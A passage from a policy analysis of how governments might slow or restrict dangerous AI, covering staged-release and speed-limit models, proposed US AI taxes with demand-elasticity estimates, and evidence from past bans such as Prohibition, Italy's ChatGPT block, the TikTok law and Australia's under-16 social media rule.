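Here *N* is the population and κ is a group size large enough to make learning certain. Λ is the value of what the test might reveal relative to the harm of adding one more person to it, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning grows with the group. If α is one half, a group a quarter the size of κ has a 50% chance of revealing the harm, and doubling Λ quadruples the best group size. A regulator following this rule runs large tests when it has a lot to learn and the test is fairly harmless.

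Financial regulators already do something similar. Since 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have adopted the approach. Some governments have also confined self-driving cars to pilot areas before deciding whether to allow them more widely.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer can reverse the first release, which is reasonable for a hosted model but wrong for an open-weight one. A small test would also be likely to miss rare misuse. If one person in a million is malicious, a random group of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including a malicious person. Paying experts to attack the model, which Guerreiro and colleagues count as a kind of testing, helps to find misuse that a small test would miss. But tests can themselves do harm, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

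### Waiting for news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes instead that adoption can be partly irreversible. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, with damage proportional to its capabilities. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

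People learn by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

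Faster progress in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress would make a disaster more harmful. Faster progress also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

These timescales shouldn't be taken literally. The 20% is the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser disasters. The result also holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster progress justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so at 3.8% growth the far future counts almost as much as the present, which makes the possible damage very large.

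The paper's formula for the best tax on a sector is very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If a disaster would harm outsiders by as much as the sector produces, the paper's starting values give a tax of about 36% of the sector's output at 2.6% growth and 250% at 3.8%. A 250% tax is effectively a ban, so a difference of 1.2 percentage points in assumed growth is enough to change which instrument the theory supports.

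Without regulation, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and sometimes the wrong firms go first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax delays everyone without changing who goes first. Separate taxes for each sector would correct the order, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the possible damage. A cruder alternative is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a well-chosen ban is always better than doing nothing, and adding a tax improves the outcome further. Such a ban would be hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, though, since the same subscription can serve a school and a power company.

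In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, people learn only by using the product, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's they learn only by waiting. People presumably learn about AI in both ways, so each model leaves one out. Years without harm are also less reassuring if the technology keeps changing, because ten safe years with weak AI systems may be little evidence that a strong one is safe.

### Speed limits

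*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology it can't scale back down, and may know more about the dangers than the regulator does. It also has more to gain from success than society does, or less to lose from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how much the technology can grow in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in.

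The cap works because a company keen to expand will slow down voluntarily only with good reason, such as having learned something worrying or expecting to learn more soon. Society benefits from that caution too, so the regulator can leave the company free below the cap. Among rules with the same guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. That matters because a company might ignore a rule it expected the regulator to abandon. But a rule that is best in the worst case may still be too cautious on average, and the proof does not give a figure for the cap.

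Gan tries to quantify the problem and faces Weitzman's choice again. If a regulator tells a developer how to divide its compute between customers, safety research and building better models, it determines when new capabilities arrive but not how dangerous they are. Capping the monthly risk of catastrophe instead would limit the danger but leave the length of the delay open. A government worried about foreign rivals might want both a risk cap and a deadline, but whether it can have both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

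Gan's scenario takes its inputs from the judgements of the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Safety research has to cut the final model's monthly risk by a factor of 57 within 30 months. Even if developers put all their compute into safety, this is possible only if the research is at least 57% as productive as those judgements imply. Gan's plan would need somewhat higher productivity, because it also leaves compute for development. At the lowest productivity at which it works, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% with development at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

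Enforcing such a ceiling would mean measuring the risk itself, and no regulator knows how to do that yet. A regulator enforcing a complete pause would only need to check that nobody was using compute to train or improve models.

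## Could a tax slow the spread of dangerous AI?

A small tax would do little to slow the spread of AI. The token-tax bill before Congress starts with rates of only 2% and 3%, and AI prices have been falling so fast that another five days or so of decline could offset them. A tax heavy enough to double prices would delay the spread by a few months. Better arguments for taxing AI are that the money could pay for oversight and that a tax on very large training runs could slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

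### What a government could tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who would pay, including data-centre owners, chip importers and employers who automate. Five possible tax bases matter most for slowing AI's spread.

| Tax base | What the tax would discourage | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Long answers, and AI agents that work for hours | Training, and downloaded models that people run themselves |
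| AI revenue | Paid services | Free services, and a developer's own use of its models |
| Chips | New computing capacity of any kind | Chips already installed |
| Electricity | Power-hungry computing | Efficiency gains that get more AI from the same power |
| Training compute | Very large training runs | Use of models that already exist |

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen point out that a token tax would not cover most of the work of creating new models. A tax on buying data-centre computing would also cover training, but the biggest developers could avoid it by building their own data centres. An electricity tax would apply to those too, and utilities already meter data centres' electricity use, but owners could still build their next data centre in another state or country. Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied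 directly to data centres' electricity use.

None of the five tracks danger closely. Searching a hospital's servers for flaws may take no more tokens than searching one's own.

American tax law currently encourages investment in AI. Ramzanali notes that states exempt data centres from sales taxes and that federal law lets companies write off new equipment quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, although not all of that relates to AI. A government that wanted slower growth could start by withdrawing some of these breaks, without needing a new definition of a token.

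### The proposals of 2026

Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers began choosing a tax before deciding what it should achieve. Still, most sponsors say they want to raise money for people AI may hurt. *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describe most of the plans below.

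| Sponsor | What the plan would tax | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs (House) | Tokens or AI revenue | Jobs in building, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Kelly (Senate) | AI output, digital advertising and excess profits | Unemployment benefits, job programmes and small businesses |
| Warren (Senate) | Data centres' energy use | Health care, jobs and education |
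| Wyden (Senate) | New data centres | Affected workers and communities |
| Sanders (Senate) | Large AI companies, once, in shares | Dividends to the public and social programmes |
| McMorrow (Michigan state senate) | Tokens in commercial use | Apprenticeships |

The House bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), is the most detailed on rates. Introduced on August 6, it would charge a large AI company 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and increase as it rises above that. The bill would also create a Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor. In an interview in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Representative Greg Casar says that using two measures stops companies from gaming the system. The token measure yields more only if a company's tokens are worth over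 one and a half times its AI revenue, which could happen if the company gives much of its output away.

The bill's tax rate follows national unemployment, so a developer pays the same whether or not its customers replace their workers. Yet in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, co-sponsor Sara Jacobs describes the bill as taxing certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts". A dangerous model released during full employment would face the lowest rate.

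Senator Mark Kelly introduced a broader bill in September. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), it would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. It had no co-sponsors. One of its three taxes would charge for AI use based on the amount of data generated. The bill defines a unit of "computational processing" as 10 kilobytes of binary data, according to a Bloomberg Tax column quoted in Leahey (2026).

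Ten kilobytes is about 10,000 characters of plain text, or some 1,700 words. A short program that breaks into a server would fit in one ten-kilobyte unit, while a five-megabyte picture would count as 500. If only the finished output counts, a brief answer that took hours to compute would be taxed as little as one produced at once. One advantage over taxing tokens is that a kilobyte is the same size for everyone, whereas companies divide text into tokens in different ways and could change their methods to cut the tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a sceptic who doubts that anyone can define a token.

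Kelly's tax on excess profits would currently do little to slow the leading developers. Ramzanali says OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. If developers could deduct training costs as a normal business expense, a profitable developer could even reduce its tax bill by training more.

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would give the government a 50% stake in AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, earlier proposed a similar one-time tax paid in shares. A one-time tax doesn't change the cost of a company's next token or training run. But the shares in Sanders's plan carry votes, so a government that wanted restraint could press for it as a shareholder. The government would also own half of the profits from growth, though.

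Few of these plans are meant to reduce AI use. Warren's would encourage data centres to save energy, and Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots partly because he thinks the current system nudges firms towards replacing people. Ostertag (2026) says in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that some supporters of a compute tax do want to slow AI's rise.

Opponents of taxing AI tend to assume that a tax would slow its spread. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere. Ostertag expects slower productivity growth and investment moving abroad, with little benefit to workers. The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that such a tax would discourage the investment that makes AI cheaper and more widely available. That is a real drawback, but wide availability is part of the problem for anyone worried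 about dangerous capabilities. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, calls on Congress to prohibit taxes that single out AI.

Brookings' *Future tax policy* argues for distinguishing AI that people buy as a final service from AI that firms use as productive capital. Economists usually prefer to tax what people consume rather than the tools used to produce it. Applied strictly, this rule would tax a companion chatbot but exempt a model that a company uses to find flaws. The rule makes sense for raising money, but it is a poor way to target dangerous AI.

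### How customers respond to price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how demand for AI responds to price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models. The paper checks other findings about the market against records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

Better models cost more and also attract more customers, so simply comparing prices with sales makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues got around this with open-weight models, which many companies host and sell at different prices. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day, allowed for each host's lasting advantages, and adjusted for speed and for how much text it accepts. In simplified form, they estimated

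log(tokens sold) = *e* × log(price) + other factors

where *e* is the price elasticity. Across 32,539 daily observations, *e* came out at −1.11, compared with −0.55 in the cruder comparison. A host that raises its price by 10% therefore loses about 10% of its sales. The standard error is 0.22, so the data fit anything from about −0.7 to −1.5.

A tax on the whole market would cut use by less than this. When one host raises its price, customers can buy the same model from another, but a uniform tax would raise every host's price. Demirer and colleagues say market-wide elasticities are substantially smaller, though they don't estimate one. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the measured response comes from this routing rather than from customers' decisions.

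These figures also don't describe people who pay a flat monthly fee for a chatbot. They pay nothing extra for another question, so a token tax would affect them only if the company raised the fee or tightened its limits. But firms take time to decide whether to build AI into their work, so a tax that lasted for years could reduce use more than the short-run estimate suggests.

The next table assumes that sellers pass the whole tax on to customers. If the elasticity *e* stays constant, a tax at rate *t* cuts use by 1 − (1 + *t*)^*e*. The column for −0.5 illustrates a weaker market-wide response, and the last column shows how long prices would take to return to their pre-tax level if they fell tenfold a year.

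| Tax | Cut in use if *e* = −1.1 | Cut in use if *e* = −0.5 | Time for falling prices to cancel the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 1.5% | 5 days |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 15 days |
| 100% | 53% | 29% | 3.6 months |
| 900% | 92% | 68% | 1 year |

The 3% row is close to the House bill's starting rate. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% token tax.

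Demirer and colleagues found that prices fell even faster than tenfold a year. The lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. At that pace, a price doubled by a tax would return to its original level in about ten weeks. The tax would still delay when a given capability reaches a given price, and customers would use less AI than they would have without it.

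A delay of a few months can be valuable, as it was to the defenders preparing for the PHP flaws. But a tax that doubled the price of AI would be expensive for every hospital, school and programmer, and the delay would help only if somebody used it to fix things.

The average price that customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Falling prices therefore give little relief to a buyer who always wants the newest model, and a tax would keep costing that buyer more. The tax delays only those who are waiting for last year's best model to become cheap.

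### A fixed charge per token

Governments could also charge a fixed amount per token instead of a percentage. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 from a frontier model and $1 from an older one. A tax of $1 per million tokens raises the prices to $11 and $2. The frontier model then costs 5.5 times as much as the older one instead of ten times, whereas a percentage tax would leave the ratio at ten. Some customers will therefore switch to the frontier model, which has the more dangerous capabilities, and if enough of them do, frontier use could rise despite the tax.

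Demirer and colleagues' price data suggest that a flat tax per token would fall most heavily on low-priced uses such as translation, which is among the least dangerous things a model does. In late 2025, customers using AI for translation paid an average of $0.17 per million tokens of text they sent in, while those using it for search-engine optimisation paid $1.40. A tax of $1 per million tokens would make translation nearly seven times as expensive but add only 71% to the price of search-engine optimisation.

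The fixed charge's one strength is that falling prices can't cancel it. If the older model's price fell to 10 cents, customers would still pay $1.10 with the charge. That would greatly slow the spread of a capability that becomes dangerous only once it is very cheap, such as mass-producing convincing spam. A government could try to protect this advantage by charging more per token for more capable models, but it would need a legal measure of capability, and companies would have a strong incentive to game it.

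Open-weight models complicate both kinds of tax. They cost 87 to 90% less than closed models at the same measured level of intelligence, according to Demirer and colleagues. Even so, their share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at about 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December. Customers evidently value something the intelligence scores don't measure, or distrust the cheaper product. Those who have turned down a discount of about 90% are unlikely to switch over a 3% tax, so the House bill would probably push few of them to open-weight models. A tax of several hundred percent would push more to switch, especially heavy users who could download a model and run it untaxed on their own machines.

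### Why tobacco taxes work

Tobacco is the best-known case of a government taxing a popular product to reduce its use. *The Economics of Tobacco and Tobacco Control*, a 2016 review by the US National Cancer Institute and the World Health Organization, found that most estimates of tobacco's price elasticity of demand are around −0.4 in rich countries and −0.5 in poorer ones. At −0.4, doubling the price cuts consumption by about a quarter. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994), Becker, Grossman and Murphy estimated that a permanent 10% price rise reduces smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. The long-run effect is larger because people who smoke less now have a weaker habit later.

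In France, the price of cigarettes roughly tripled after inflation between 1990 and 2005, and consumption per adult fell by about half. France also banned tobacco advertising in those years, so the fall wasn't due to tobacco taxes alone.

These elasticities are smaller than the one Demirer and colleagues found for AI hosts, yet tobacco taxes have reduced use a great deal. One reason is that cigarettes don't become ten times cheaper to make every year, so a tax increase keeps its effect and the next one adds to it. It also matters far less which smokers cut down than which customers stop using a flaw-finding model, because nearly every cigarette does some harm.

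A fixed charge also suits cigarettes better than AI. Public-health officials like a flat tax per pack because it narrows the relative price gap between expensive and cheap brands, which discourages smokers from switching to cheap cigarettes that are just as deadly. In AI, narrowing that gap would push customers from cheaper models towards frontier models, which are more dangerous.

Companion chatbots resemble cigarettes more closely. If using them is also a habit, a lasting price rise might reduce use by more as time passes. But the tax would have to apply to free services, and a revenue tax would raise little from a chatbot that charges its users nothing.

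### Paying for oversight

Faivre and Cen argue that AI taxes can discourage harm, compensate those harmed, and pay for regulators. Paying for regulators is the most promising use against dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't depend on customers buying less.

Governments now spend little on this. For 2026, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. NIST requested $73 million for 2027. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies were spending $8.4 billion on direct access to AI models by the middle of 2025. A 3% tax would raise about $250 million, more than three times NIST's request, and the market has grown since. Some of the spending would fall outside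 American jurisdiction, but a third of that revenue would still cover the request.

Fees on tobacco manufacturers already pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of them. California voters raised tobacco taxes in 2016 and directed part of the money to programmes that discourage children from smoking. Faivre and Cen stress that lawmakers must reserve the money in the statute if they want it to reach regulators. The House bill and Kelly's bill reserve their revenue mainly for workers.

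Tax measures can also be easier to pass in the US Senate than other legislation. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but tax measures can pass with a simple majority through a budget process called reconciliation. Senate rules exclude provisions from this process if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a tax written mainly to restrain AI might not qualify if it raised almost no money.

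A government that depends on AI taxes could become less willing to restrain AI later. If those taxes fund regulators, child care and unemployment benefits, reducing AI use would lower the government's revenue. Faivre and Cen also warn that well-funded companies may lobby for exemptions that shift the burden to smaller firms.

### A tax on large training runs

A tax on training, unlike a tax on use, applies before any sale, so it could reduce harm before release, and customers can't avoid it by switching to an existing model. A handful of developers would pay most of it.

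Such a tax could shrink training runs even if AI remained very profitable. Suppose every doubling of compute *C* is worth the same amount to a developer, and compute costs *p* per unit plus a tax at rate *t*. The developer chooses *C* to maximise

*a* ln *C* − (1 + *t*)*pC*

where *a* measures how much the developer gains from scale. The best choice is *C* = *a* / ((1 + *t*)*p*), so a 100% tax halves the size of the run. The developer spends as much as before, but half of the money now goes to the government. A developer with a fixed training budget would make the same cut.

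The length of the delay depends on how fast training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. On that estimate, halving the compute for a training run sets its developer back by roughly eight months, or less if methods now improve faster. Eight months is longer than the 3.6-month delay from a token tax at the same rate, and it is a delay in the capability itself. But the calculation assumes steady gains from scale. If most of the reward goes to whoever is first, developers may pay the tax and train almost as much, and investors may lend them the money to do it.

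Deciding what to tax would be difficult. Faivre and Cen call thresholds based on training compute or model size brittle, because companies can restructure to stay below the cutoff. A developer might split one training run into several or put more effort into improving a finished model. A tax on all training would avoid this, but it would fall on a small firm adapting somebody else's model for medical use, and on work that makes models safer. A tax credit for models that pass safety tests could help, although Faivre and Cen expect some companies to pass the tests without much reducing the underlying risk.

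Faivre and Cen also doubt that a government can put a price on catastrophic risk, since they describe both its probability and its expected harm as inherently speculative. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If a training run adds one chance in 10,000 of causing it, the tax that covers the expected harm is $1 billion, which a leading developer might well pay. If the run adds one chance in 100, the tax is $100 billion, which amounts to a ban. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least this factor of 100. Faivre and Cen also worry that a company that has paid may treat the tax as permission to cause damage that can't be undone.

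Developers can also move training abroad more easily than they can move their customers. A model trained overseas can still serve American users, so a national tax on training would need either similar taxes elsewhere or a matching charge on foreign-trained models sold at home. A government that could measure training compute well enough to tax it could also cap it, which would be safer if one more step in scale might be disastrous. Unlike a cap, though, a tax would raise money for testing the models developers build.

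## What happens when a government forbids a popular digital product?

Bans on popular products usually reduce use, but by less than lawmakers intended, and governments often soften or abandon them. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. TikTok was unavailable in the United States for half a day, and the government then did not enforce the law against it for a year. Australia has kept its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, but three months after it began, about four in ten children aged 10 to 15 still had an account. Big companies can switch off a product overnight, but it is much harder for them to block only some users, and for a government to keep insisting on a ban once users complain.

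### Alcohol Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcohol from January 1920 to December 1933. Drinking it remained legal. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimated consumption from things that tend to rise with it: deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis.

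| Period | Estimated consumption, compared with before Prohibition |
|---|---|
| Start of Prohibition | About 30% |
| Later years of Prohibition | 60 to 70% |
| Just after repeal | About the same as in the later years |
| Within a decade of repeal | Roughly back to the old level |

Each of these measures has flaws. Arrests for drunkenness can fall even if people drink as much as before, and cirrhosis takes years to develop, so deaths from it lag behind changes in drinking. Cirrhosis deaths had also begun to fall before 1920, and Dills and Miron (2004), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimate that national Prohibition reduced them by only 10 to 20%.

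A lasting cut of 30 to 40% in drinking would be a big effect, larger than the cut in smoking from doubling the price of tobacco. But voters repealed Prohibition after years of organised crime and patchy enforcement, and during a depression that made the lost alcohol taxes seem harder to afford. New York had repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, leaving enforcement to a small force of federal agents.

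Drinking in the United States did not jump when Prohibition ended in 1933. Perhaps the ban was no longer restraining people much by then, or perhaps habit, poverty and the new alcohol taxes kept consumption down for a while. We can't tell these explanations apart from the estimates.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a vast scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored the service in late April, after adding an age question and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data.

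Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's sudden block of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change in Austria and France, where ChatGPT was still available. They report in their summary that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

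That figure covers only *releases*, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to download. On a typical day, about 2.4% of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error allows for a fall of anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for developers who listed no organisation. A release tends to come at the end of a longer piece of work, so postponing one by two days is a much smaller loss than writing half as much code.

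A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a quite different conclusion.

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure | Whether a developer published a release that day | Whether a developer did any of several kinds of productive work that day, plus the quality of that work |
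| How it groups developers | By whether they list an organisation | By experience |
| Main finding | Releases halved for two working days | Less experienced developers did more and better work; experienced ones did slightly less routine work |

In the later version, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the two working days after the ban, and the effect then shrank. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, though they resolved slightly fewer issues and bugs. The sample, the measure and the grouping all changed between versions, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The later version is the larger study and the better guide, and it does not support the claim that the ban halved Italian programmers' output.

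Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners became more productive after losing ChatGPT because it often gave wrong answers that they were slow to notice. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about the effects of a ban today, because coding models have improved enormously since 2023. Blocking a current model would probably harm its users much more.

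People also looked for ways round the block. The 2023 paper tracked Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Both rose significantly in Italy compared with a weighted mix of other EU countries chosen to resemble it before the ban. The 2024 version describes this evidence as tentative, and people who search for a VPN may not go on to use one. The 2023 paper also includes a guess that developers lost time setting up these tools, but no direct evidence of it.

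Many developers did not need to get around the ban, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were also accessible, although Google had then opened Bard only to users in the United States and Britain. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one product, and a country that lost every AI coding tool might have fared worse.

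### The TikTok law

In April 2024, Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business by January 19, 2025 or lose the market. Lawmakers feared that China's government could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users or influence what they saw. The law forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute or support the app, but people could still legally use it. Companies that broke the law faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, which could have come to $850 billion.

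The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, accepting the government's concern about data. TikTok went dark the following evening. It returned about half a day later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement.

Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and extended the delay four times. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February, when the attorney general persuaded them with written assurances to restore it. Meanwhile, anyone who already had the app could keep using it.

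The shutdown was too short to show how Americans would have managed without TikTok, but some evidence comes from the days before it. Reuters reported that more than 700,000 new users joined RedNote, another Chinese app, in two days. If the concern was Chinese access to Americans' data, those users had moved to a riskier app.

In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. The venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. Critics question whether this satisfies the law, which forbids the venture from cooperating with ByteDance on running the algorithm.

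The law failed to remove TikTok, but it worked better as a threat. ByteDance had resisted a sale for years and would probably have kept resisting without the possibility of a ban. Italy likewise used its block to obtain changes to ChatGPT, and lifted it once OpenAI had made them. A government that wants one specific change from a developer may therefore gain something from a ban that it would never be willing to maintain. But the threat weakens each time a deadline passes without enforcement.

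### Australia's under-16 rule

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considers ten platforms to be covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), but children and parents face no penalties.

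eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the first results of a two-year study of the rule. The regulator surveyed 4,121 children and one parent of each just before the ban, then questioned about a quarter of those families again in March and April. The comparisons below come from the 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both times.

| Platform | Had their own account: before | After three months | Used it in past four weeks: before | After three months |
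|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Account ownership fell more than use because the law applies to accounts, and a child can still watch YouTube without logging in or borrow a parent's or friend's account. Even before the ban, about a third of the children were using restricted platforms without an account of their own. About 13% of all the children went from having an account to having none, made up of 10% who kept using the platforms and only 3% who stopped.

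Watching without an account may still be an improvement, because a logged-out child gets a less personalised feed and can't easily exchange messages with strangers. But a teenager without an account also loses any safety settings attached to it. The children did not report using social media any less often than before.

Of those who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% had used a VPN, and 10.9% had help from a parent. Children could give more than one reason. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, eSafety's academic partner on the study, argues that the result therefore has more to do with platforms than with teenagers' cunning.

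Some activity moved elsewhere. The share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Pinterest, which the rule does not cover, gained users, but so did Reddit, which is covered. Children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

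The survey has no comparison group of children outside the ban, so some of these changes could reflect the time of year or the children getting older. Children may also be less willing to admit to having an account now that the ban is in place.

Independent research found even less change. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same three months and found insufficient evidence of any substantive early effect. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). These results are compatible with eSafety's figures, because a sample this small could easily miss a fall of four or five percentage points in use.

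The number of deleted accounts makes the ban look far more effective than the survey does. Platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to The Star's *‘A minute to get around it’* (2026). But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and the survey implies that roughly 200,000 fewer of them had an account. Many children have several accounts, on different platforms or the same one, and some open another after losing one.

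eSafety planned a further survey for June and July 2026, but a year after the ban began, news reports were still relying on the three-month results. A commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile, described in AdNews' *Most under 16’s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), found in June that 78% of under-16s still had access and that only 31% had ever faced an age check by face scan. Its estimate of use is close to eSafety's, though a company's own survey is weaker evidence.

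Enforcement seems to have tightened since then. Meta says it removed 1,536,000 under-16 accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the first year. It had reported about 750,000 by August, according to *Under pressure from Australia* (Smalley, 2026), so around half of the removals came in the last few months of that year. It is not known whether those children stayed off the platforms.

### Why some bans work better than others

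OpenAI and TikTok could each block a whole country almost at once because they only needed to know roughly where a user was, which an internet address usually shows. Platforms in Australia have to work out how old a user is, and a company that would rather keep its users can do this badly. eSafety's March compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), describes platforms that let children repeat an age check until it classed them as 16 or over. A ban is easier to enforce through a few large companies than against countless small sellers, whom police had to chase during Prohibition in the 1920s, but this works best when the companies can easily tell whom the rule covers.

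Blocking a hosted AI model for a whole country is simpler than blocking it only for dangerous users, because their internet addresses look like anyone else's.

People could evade the bans cheaply in all the digital cases. A VPN costs a few dollars a month, and most Australian children didn't need one. VPN use was low because the checks were weak, not because VPNs are hard to use. If platforms start checking properly, more children will probably try one. Stronger checks can still reduce use of the banned product, because some people will give up when evasion takes effort, as many drinkers did in 1920. Someone who has downloaded an AI model can keep using it without having to evade a block on hosted services.

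People tolerate a ban more easily when they have good substitutes. Australian children still had messaging and games, and two thirds of them said the rule had made no difference. But if the substitute carries the same risk, the ban inconveniences people without protecting anyone. Blocking one chatbot would not stop attackers from finding flaws to exploit if a rival model could find them equally well. A ban on a dangerous capability would have to cover every comparable model, which would hurt ordinary users far more than Italy's block did and give them more reason to oppose the ban.

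A ban also depends on the government's willingness to enforce it. The TikTok law threatened penalties large enough to frighten any company, and they frightened Apple and Google until the president made it clear that nobody would have to pay. Australia's maximum fine is less than two hours of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024. In June the government announced plans to double it, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Even then, the fine may matter less than the bad publicity that comes with it.

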